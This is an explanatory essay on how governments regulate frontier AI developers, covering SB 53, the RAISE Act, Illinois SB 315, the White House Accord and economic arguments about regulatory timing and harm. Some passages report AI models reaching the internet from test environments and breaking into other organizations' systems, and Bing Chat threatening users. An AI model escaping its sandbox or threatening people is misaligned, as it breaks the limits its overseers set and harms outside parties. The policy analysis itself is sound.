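# How governments decide on AI oversight: when to regulate, which risks justify it, and what frontier developers must do

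## What there is to oversee, and which rules already exist

Frontier AI oversight is government supervision of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It includes statutes that require a company to publish its safety plans, agreements under which a government laboratory tests a model before its public release, and the ordinary law of negligence and fraud, which applied to AI companies before any AI-specific rules existed. The statutes and testing agreements are new. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), described it as the first frontier AI safety law in the nation. The US Congress has passed no comparable law.

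According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), people knew AI two years earlier mainly as a research aid and image generator, but current frontier models solve long multistep problems, write code and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Some of these attacks happened while developers were still testing the models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* also mentions incidents during testing at OpenAI and Meta.

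### What counts as a frontier model, and who trains one

Legislators define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, because a court could not easily apply a test such as "among the most capable of its time". The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad set of data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting up the training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same figure.

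Computing power is a convenient stand-in for what a model can do. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but has to build and test the model to learn its actual capabilities. This measure will miss some dangerous models. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation.

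Few companies train such models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also train large general-purpose models. New York and Illinois impose their heavier duties only on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

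### Where in a model's life a rule can bite

A model's life has four stages that matter to a drafter: training, internal deployment, release, and use after release.

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of chips. Under New York's RAISE Act, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins such a run, before it has anything to sell, but neither New York nor Illinois limits the run itself. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

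The developer may then use the model inside the company, for instance to write software or help build its successor. Outsiders see little of this use, and a law that covers only "deployment" can miss it entirely. New York's RAISE Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so legislators added separate duties for internal use, including regularly sending a summary of risk assessments to a state office.

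Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The break-in began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. Under that description, the bill would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

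Release is a natural checkpoint because it happens on a known date that the developer chooses. New York requires a public report on the model by that date, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release. After release, rules cover incidents, misuse and shutdown. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

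The line between stages can also decide which government has authority. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years while leaving them free to regulate what happens after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) pointed out that many state laws do not clearly separate the two. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public plainly concerns deployment, but it is much less clear which stage the rule regulates if it forces a company to retrain the model before offering it.

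### Before or after harm, by promise or by law

Some rules require a developer to publish a plan, run a test or obtain a permit before any harm occurs, and penalize it for skipping that step. If a large developer fails to publish a required document or departs from its own safety framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, without having to show that the violation harmed anyone.

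Liability and prosecution apply after harm. They require an injury, a cause and someone to hold responsible, and they shape a company's conduct beforehand only to the extent that the company expects to pay. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and President Trump's lead official on AI, argued in an interview that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws are enough to deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Incident reporting is harder to classify because the duty begins after an event, often one in which someone has died or been hurt, but its purpose is to prevent the next one.

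Voluntary and binding rules differ in what happens to a company that does not comply. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The Accord has no penalties and does not require the companies to publish their audits, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* noted. President Trump called it morally binding.

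A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on developers. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group under Clayton, has set December 31 as the date by which frontier developers must hire their external auditors. Hashim and colleagues even say that the MONITOR Act, which would make approval before release compulsory, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. But the text of the executive order of June 2, 2026 on testing before release leaves participation to the developer, as PBS News reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company that wants the government's goodwill may not feel free to decline.

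Legislators can also turn a voluntary practice into a duty. New York's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks on their own, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. It therefore required large developers to have a framework and made breaching it punishable, though each developer still chooses most of what goes into it.

### Five families of answer

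Proposals for overseeing frontier developers fall into five families. The first and most restrained relies only on existing law, which was Clayton's position. The second is voluntary commitments, such as the Accord and the agreements under which CAISI evaluates major developers' models before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The third is disclosure duties, which require a company to tell the public or the state how it manages risk and are the basis of California's and New York's laws. The fourth is outside verification or licensing, which adds a judgment by someone other than the developer. Illinois requires an annual independent audit, the federal FRONTIER Act would use licensed auditors, and the MONITOR Act would make release depend on approval. The fifth is prohibition or pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would bar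 the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Real regimes mix these approaches. Illinois combines disclosure with audits, and the SAFE AI Act would include government testing, a power to block release, and new liability for developers.

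### The regimes as of December 2026

| Regime | Legal status | Date of effect | Type of duty | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | Documentation; risk management for models with systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California SB 53 | In force | January 1, 2026 | Disclosure and incident reporting | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general |
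| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure and incident reporting | Office within the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Disclosure, incident reporting and outside audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | January 22, 2026 | Transparency and risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT |
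| China, interim measures on generative AI services | In force | August 15, 2023 | Security assessment, filing and content rules | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | None | Voluntary testing | AI Security Institute, without enforcement powers |
| US executive order on frontier models | In force; voluntary for developers | June 2, 2026 | Government access before release | National Security Agency and other federal agencies |
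| White House Accord | Voluntary | September 29, 2026 | Internal controls and outside audit | No regulator; Super Intelligence Force coordinates |
| US FRONTIER Act | Pending bill | None | Disclosure, incident reporting and outside audit | Commerce Department |

New York's date comes from the RAISE Act, and the state's codified section on developers' filings, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), gives the same one. Alston & Bird (2026) give January 1, 2026 for California. In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Its state filings and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, and its frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European dates come from Article 113 of the AI Act. China's measures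 apply to services that a company offers to the public but not to research that it keeps in house, so they largely don't cover internal deployment.

The binding American rules are therefore state rules, and only California's has been in force long enough to have any record. They are also deliberately modest. Governor Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly committee analysis described its successor as much narrower and "very light-touch". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The texts partly support this view. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, but only Illinois requires an audit.

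Federal policy could change soon. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and gave it 120 days, until February 1, 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. In Congress, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and Trahan has since revised it without his formal support. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take over both chambers.

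### The order of the decisions

Drafters do best to decide first whether a law should act before or after harm occurs. A legislature that acts only after harm can leave most of the work to the courts and needs no list of covered models. One that wants to act earlier has to specify which harms it wants to prevent, because a company cannot assess its model against danger in general. New York and Illinois chose the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The draft Great American AI Act omitted the words "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum observed, so it might have covered damage that builds up over many small events.

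Once a law names a harm, its drafter can limit how much risk of that harm is acceptable or let each developer set its own thresholds, as New York and Illinois do. The choice affects how many companies the law should cover. Proving that a model stays below a strict limit is expensive, which argues for covering few companies, while a short public report costs little and can be required of more. New York requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, but only large ones must add their risk assessments.

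The duties build on one another. In Illinois, an outside auditor largely checks a developer against the framework the developer wrote and published, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass. An official who wants to stop a model needs findings to justify the order. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, those findings would have to show an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the order would depend on how the drafter defined harm. Courts may also use the same documents to decide who pays, since they record what a developer knew and when.

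All of this determines what kind of overseer the law needs. An office that receives reports can be small, whereas the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, and the government would have to find people able to do that work. A state that cannot hire such people may have to rule out licensing from the start. The first draft of a law also needs to provide for later revision. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and by then developers will probably have replaced the models it was written for.

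## Deciding when to act: before harm, after harm, or at a set trigger

A government that regulates a new technology early has to guess which harms the technology will cause, but if it waits, the technology may become too well established to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Changing a young technology is cheap because few people depend on it, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and customers have arranged their work around it, so any change is slow and expensive.

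A law written early can miss later developments, as the EU AI Act shows. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators had to add such rules while negotiating the bill. Acting late is also risky, because it is hard to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Collingridge's dilemma does not settle whether regulating too early or too late is worse. Economists have studied that question since the 1970s, first for decisions about wild land and recently for AI.

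### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced the idea that waiting has value when a decision is irreversible and better information is expected. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) set out the argument in a two-period model.

Suppose developing a valley earns $10 million now. Later it will either earn another $100 million or cost $60 million in environmental damage, with equal chances. Developing now is worth $30 million on average (10 + 50 − 30). If the government waits but learns nothing, developing later is worth $20 million on average, so it should develop now. If it will learn the outcome while it waits, it can develop in the good case and decline in the bad one, which makes waiting worth $50 million on average. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with information and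 waiting without it, here $30 million. An analyst who uses only today's averages omits this value and will recommend developing too soon.

Waiting is not always best. If the valley had earned more than $30 million at once, the government should have gone ahead, even though it could not undo the decision and would have learned more by waiting.

People disagree about which step in AI policy is irreversible. Those who want early rules say it is the release of a dangerous model. But the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, warns that a regulatory regime is often harder to change than its designers expect. Quasi-option value therefore favors whichever step is easier to undo. On this ground, a reporting duty that a legislature can repeal is easier to justify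 than a licensing system that an industry has reorganized itself around.

### Does learning about harm require adoption?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. A sector should switch when

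αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the output the sector gains at once, where Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the believed probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck with the technology. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's output plus the damage δ in excess of the new technology's output. Both grow, at rates g_O and g_N, and the planner discounts them at the rate ρ.

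The planner considers a disaster less likely with each year that passes without one, and so adopts the technology slowly at first and then faster. With Acemoglu and Lensman's example values, a 20% belief that a disaster will happen falls to about 8% after twenty years without one. They assumed that a disaster would take twenty years to arrive on average, that half the sectors could not switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then took about 40 years if the new technology grew by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grew by 3.8%.

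A better technology should spread more slowly only if the damage it could cause would exceed what it produces. For smaller damage, faster growth favors faster adoption. In the formula, the last term grows very large as g_N approaches ρ, because damage increases with the technology's capabilities. A short delay also sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a track record.

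In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and reaches a different answer. Their planner learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his model, the planner learns only from real use, and wider use makes a harm easier to detect.

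In another example with invented figures, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 in each period. Adopting it for one period loses 0.4 on average (1 − 0.35 × 4), so a planner who cannot learn from using it should refuse. But full use in the first period would reveal whether AI is harmful. The 65% chance of finding that it is safe and collecting the benefit again is worth about 0.59 today (0.65 × 0.9), if the second period counts for nine-tenths of the first. Because this exceeds the expected loss of 0.4, the planner gains on average by adopting a technology that it expects to be harmful on balance, provided that it can stop after the first period.

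Gans's results, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything, are as follows:

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; faster or unchanged if it expects net harm |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; no change if it expects net harm |

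The two papers disagree about whether society can learn about AI's harms without adopting AI. In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann had already distinguished between learning that requires use and learning that doesn't, and they considered which one applies an empirical question. Someone has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but a biologist can find out whether a forest has medicinal plants while it is still standing. Fisher and Hanemann added that when use is the only way to learn, the amount needed matters, because a few exploratory wells may be enough. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans similarly recommends running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing development.

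The best time to act probably depends on the type of harm. Before anyone outside the company uses a model, a developer can test whether it finds software flaws or explains how to make a pathogen. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well where laboratory conditions match those outside, as with drugs and building codes, but thinks they work badly where people change their behavior in response to AI, as in schools. Developers can mostly test for the mass-casualty harms in the New York and Illinois statutes, and those harms would be very hard to reverse, so Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption seems to fit them better. Learning from laboratory tests has its own risks, though, as the break-ins that began inside developers' tests showed.

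A pause also has different effects on different risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic study of how fast to develop AI, uses a distinction between risk that accrues with time and risk that accrues with progress. A pause avoids the danger that comes with each new advance but does not reduce the danger from models already in use, which people face for as long as the pause lasts.

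All these models concern how fast to develop or adopt AI. They give much less reason to delay a rule that only produces information. A duty to report test results or incidents helps the government learn regardless of whether the knowledge comes from the laboratory or from use.

### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, has argued for "permissionless innovation", under which the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. The White House took a similar position in its March 2026 legislative framework, and Jay Clayton has since done the same.

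The best support for this position is the record of governments that acted early. Winter and Bullock supply much of this evidence, though they do not share Thierer's conclusion. Strict regulation of nuclear power may have led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because it kept a cleaner source of energy too expensive to compete. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it largely obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of Governor Newsom's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

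The prospect of legal change can also discourage patenting. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Trade groups mainly stress the cost of complying with inconsistent rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December 2026 that such rules burden small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also said that lawmakers should decide what an AI audit measures before requiring one.

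This case is strong against detailed rules for a technology that is still changing, but weaker against rules meant to prevent the harms that frontier laws name. Existing law works mainly by making someone pay after harm occurs, and no developer could cover the damages from a disaster that killed thousands of people. Winter and Bullock illustrate the distinction with nuclear technology, where someone may think that governments overregulated power stations and still oppose letting private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

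### Evidence-based policy and its critics

A more moderate position accepts regulation in principle but requires evidence first. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. It proposes that researchers classify the risks, study the marginal risk of each (what AI adds to dangers that exist without it), classify the possible policies, and plan which policy suits which circumstances. The advantage of this approach is that governments would focus their limited attention on dangers shown to be real.

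Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence is not neutral, partly because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a clean record can mislead: the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Requiring a high standard of proof before regulating can therefore keep that proof from emerging, because without regulation nobody has to produce it.

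Casper and colleagues also compare present calls for evidence with those of earlier industries. In 1965, for example, a doctor testifying to Congress on tobacco urged it not to act without reasonably positive evidence. They add that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry positions that the article did not disclose. A later version of the article notes that several authors have unlisted affiliations.

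The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can delay regulation by demanding evidence. It cannot show that a particular demand is in bad faith, and an argument is not wrong just because the person making it did not disclose a job. The point about who holds the evidence is more serious, because it applies even if everyone is honest.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors reserve their high standard of evidence for highly committal policy. They also call for incident reporting and a registry, though they don't say what part regulators should play. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list fifteen objectives for such rules. Both groups could support a law requiring developers to publish their test results, but they would disagree about a licensing law.

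The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, took this middle course in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the Bommasani article, was one of its three leaders. The report counted modelling, simulation and the history of other industries as evidence, along with observed harm, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. It recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 followed three months later.

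### Writing the trigger in advance

A legislature can also decide now what it will do if a set trigger is met. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). In his main example, if a developer finds that its model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, it must make sure that users cannot easily get such help from the model. Until then, the commitment requires little of the developer beyond testing.

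People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will develop a dangerous ability can still agree on an if-then rule, which requires a safeguard only once a test finds that ability. Someone who thinks the ability will never appear expects the rule to impose almost no burden, and someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard in time. The rule also answers the complaint that regulators act on speculation, because they act only on a test result.

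A rule that takes effect at a set trigger depends on the test used to decide whether a model has reached it. If developers test their own models, they control when the rule takes effect, and those under commercial pressure have reason to interpret an ambiguous result as falling short of the trigger. Legislators can also choose the wrong trigger, as they did with the $100 million figure in SB 1047. Winter and Bullock favor if-then rules but would let an agency update the definitions, which is faster than passing a new statute but gives unelected officials more power.

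### Building the capacity to act

Winter and Bullock propose more broadly that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. Governments would begin with reporting duties, whistleblower protection and government testing, then add audits. The burden on companies can be small. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months.

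In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that a federal agency must start building expertise in AI before it is certain that serious regulation is needed. AI may have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation may then be necessary, and only the federal government could carry it out. An agency cannot acquire the expertise for this in days or months.

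Bullock illustrates the alternative with the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, which used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with advanced cyber abilities. In practice, the order forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock takes no position on whether the danger justified the order. He objects that officials, apparently taken by surprise, fell back on powers that Congress had written for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

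The proposal's weakest part is its treatment of cost. Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the expense. The same reasoning would support nearly any program with a small chance of a large benefit, so it can't help a government choose among them. The shortage of people who can evaluate a frontier model is also a bigger constraint than money, and each one a government hires has to leave other work, which may itself be safety work. Even if a government builds an agency, its leaders may not use it well. Bullock himself doubts that the commerce secretary would treat this as a priority.

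### A break-even calculation

An example with invented figures shows what the disagreement is about. A rule costs $2 billion a year and removes 30% of the chance of an accident that would do $200 billion of harm. If the accident were otherwise certain to happen in a given year, the rule would save $60 billion on average. It therefore pays for itself when the annual probability of the accident without the rule is above 2/60, or about 3.3%.

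Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (*AI Snake Oil*, 2024) would object that nobody has the data to estimate such a probability, but a legislator only needs to judge whether it is above or below 3.3%. The break-even probability also depends heavily on how well the rule works. If the rule removes 3% of the chance instead of 30%, the break-even probability rises to 33%, and hardly anyone would support the rule. Evidence about whether safeguards work may therefore be as valuable as evidence about the danger.

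Now suppose the probability is only 1% a year but will jump when models reach some dangerous ability. A legislature could pass the rule now or wait until that ability appears. Waiting saves $1.4 billion a year, which is the rule's $2 billion cost minus the $0.6 billion of harm it would have prevented. If the legislature could act on the day the ability appeared, waiting would clearly be right.

This changes if the rule takes effect two years after the trigger. If the probability jumps to 10%, the rule would be worth $6 billion a year and cost $2 billion, a net benefit of $4 billion, so two years without it would lose $8 billion. The legislature would need almost six years of savings from waiting to make up for that loss.

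| Annual probability after the trigger | Cost of a two-year delay | Waiting pays if the trigger is at least this far off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 billion | 1.4 years |
| 10% | $8 billion | 5.7 years |
| 20% | $20 billion | 14.3 years |

Waiting is still the better choice when the trigger is distant or may never come, or when the danger would rise only a little. It is also the better choice more often if the legislature shortens the delay. With a six-month delay and a jump to 10%, the 5.7-year figure falls to 1.4 years. This supports Karnofsky's and Bullock's proposals, because drafting a rule in advance and having an agency ready to apply it makes waiting less risky.

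The table leaves out discounting and covers only cases where the warning comes before the accident. If the accident is the warning, a legislature that waits will have no protections in place for the first accident.

### How long legislation takes

A two-year delay is not unusual. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. Illinois was much quicker, but its audit duty still starts in January 2028, almost eighteen months after Governor Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. California brought SB 53 into force in only three months, largely because the law requires developers to publish documents of a kind most already had.

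METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI capability grows. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months, using an 80% success rate.

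At the seven-month rate, the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubled about nine times while the EU was moving from proposal to enforcement. During the wait for Illinois's audits, it would double between two and three times at that rate, four or five times at the four-month rate, and six times at the fastest rate. Models would then handle tasks about six times as long as in July 2026 at the slowest of these rates, and nearly seventy times as long at the fastest.

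METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. A doubling in task length also does not mean that the danger has doubled. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers results above sixteen hours unreliable with its present tasks. The best models had reached that point by May, so this measure cannot show whether the trend has continued since.

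As AI models become more capable, some laws become outdated faster than others. A list of required safeguards or a threshold based on training cost may be out of date before it takes effect, while a duty to publish a safety framework applies as well to a model of 2028 as to one of 2026. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" in objecting to a proposed freeze on state laws, but the remark applies equally to any statute with a long lead time and fixed technical terms.

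### Whether 2026 supplied the evidence

Casper and colleagues collected 2024 statements from several opponents of early regulation about what evidence was missing. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. That is still true if it refers to harm that has already happened, because the incidents of 2026 were break-ins and killed no one.

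Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood the marginal risks of AI compared with earlier computer systems. Governments came much closer to understanding those risks in cybersecurity in 2026. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of software flaws that the software's makers did not know about, many of them critical. This is a developer's account of its own product, and defenders can use the same ability to repair flaws. AI agents also broke into real organizations that year without anyone instructing them to. Governments learned much less from the events of 2026 about the marginal risks of AI for biological weapons and loss of human control.

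In his veto message, Newsom asked for an approach based on empirical evidence but also said that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, before any of these events, so a less demanding bill seems to have mattered more to him than a new finding. Bommasani and his co-authors never said what a high evidentiary standard would consist of, and both sides could claim that 2026 proved them right.

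Most of these statements described a kind of evidence without saying how much would be enough. Karnofsky's approach has an advantage here, even for sceptics, because they can name the test result that would change their minds and hold others to the same standard.

According to Bullock, Mythos led administration officials who had dismissed the risks for months to consider mandatory approval before release, and its cyber abilities persuaded Representative Trahan to support a federal bill. The speakers on the December panel agreed that AI needs more oversight, but Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one. If Congress does take longer than that, and the law has the eighteen-month lead time of the SAFE AI Act, its duties would begin in mid-2029 at the earliest, about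 three years after Anthropic announced Mythos.

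## Deciding which harms justify intervention

Most of the harm that people do with AI models is already illegal. Fraud is a crime even if a model writes the letters, and an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law even if a program made the choice. A legislator who wants a new law for frontier developers has to show that existing law deals badly with some particular harm, and that the developer is the right company to regulate.

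### Five tests for a claimed risk

Severity matters partly because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Beyond that point, greater liability gives it no further reason to be careful.

Whether a harm is irreversible is a separate question from how large it is, and regulating late is worse when the harm can't be undone. A cyberattack may do a billion dollars of damage that money and a few months of work can fully repair, while even a single death is permanent.

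A model that repeats the contents of a chemistry textbook has almost no marginal risk, because anyone could learn the same things at a library. But marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model makes an attack 10% likelier to succeed than the last one did. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after the tenth release an attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start (1.1^10). Drafters can account for this cumulative increase by fixing the baseline, for instance at what people can do without any AI model.

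Economists call a harm external when it falls on someone outside the transaction. A business that buys a bad model can complain, sue or switch to a competitor. The victim of an epidemic that a model helped cause has no such leverage over the developer, so the market gives the developer too little reason to protect that person.

The remaining test is which party can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of accidents on that party. A developer controls what its model will do, but often does not know who is asking or why.

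Applied to the main harms, the tests give roughly these answers:

| Harm | Scale of one event | Can anyone undo it? | Risk added by frontier models | Who bears it | Who can best prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Up to millions of people | No | Disputed | Strangers | Developers; DNA suppliers |
| Chemical weapons | Dozens to thousands of people | No | Little public evidence | Strangers | Developers; chemical suppliers |
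| Cyberattack | Up to billions of dollars | Mostly | Considerable in 2026 | Strangers | Developers; software makers |
| Loss of control | Small so far, upper limit unknown | Depends on the case | All of it | Strangers | Developers |
| Discrimination | One person, many times over | Partly | Uncertain | Applicants and tenants | Employers and landlords; software vendors |
| Harm to children | One child | Often not | Uncertain | Young users | Company offering the chatbot |
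| Fraud | Up to millions of dollars | Sometimes | Cheaper, more convincing deception | Victims and banks | Banks; platforms; developers |
| Job loss | Gradual | Partly | Uncertain | Workers | Employers; governments |

### Biological and chemical weapons

An epidemic could kill millions of people who had no dealings with the developer, and nobody could undo the harm. People who accept this still disagree about marginal risk, which is the risk an AI model adds to what already exists without it.

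The best evidence on beginners in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

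Four participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though chance could explain the gap. They also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that range implies a rate of about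 5% to 16% with AI. The trial therefore counts against the claim that mid-2025 models gave beginners the skills of virologists, but it doesn't rule out a worrying improvement.

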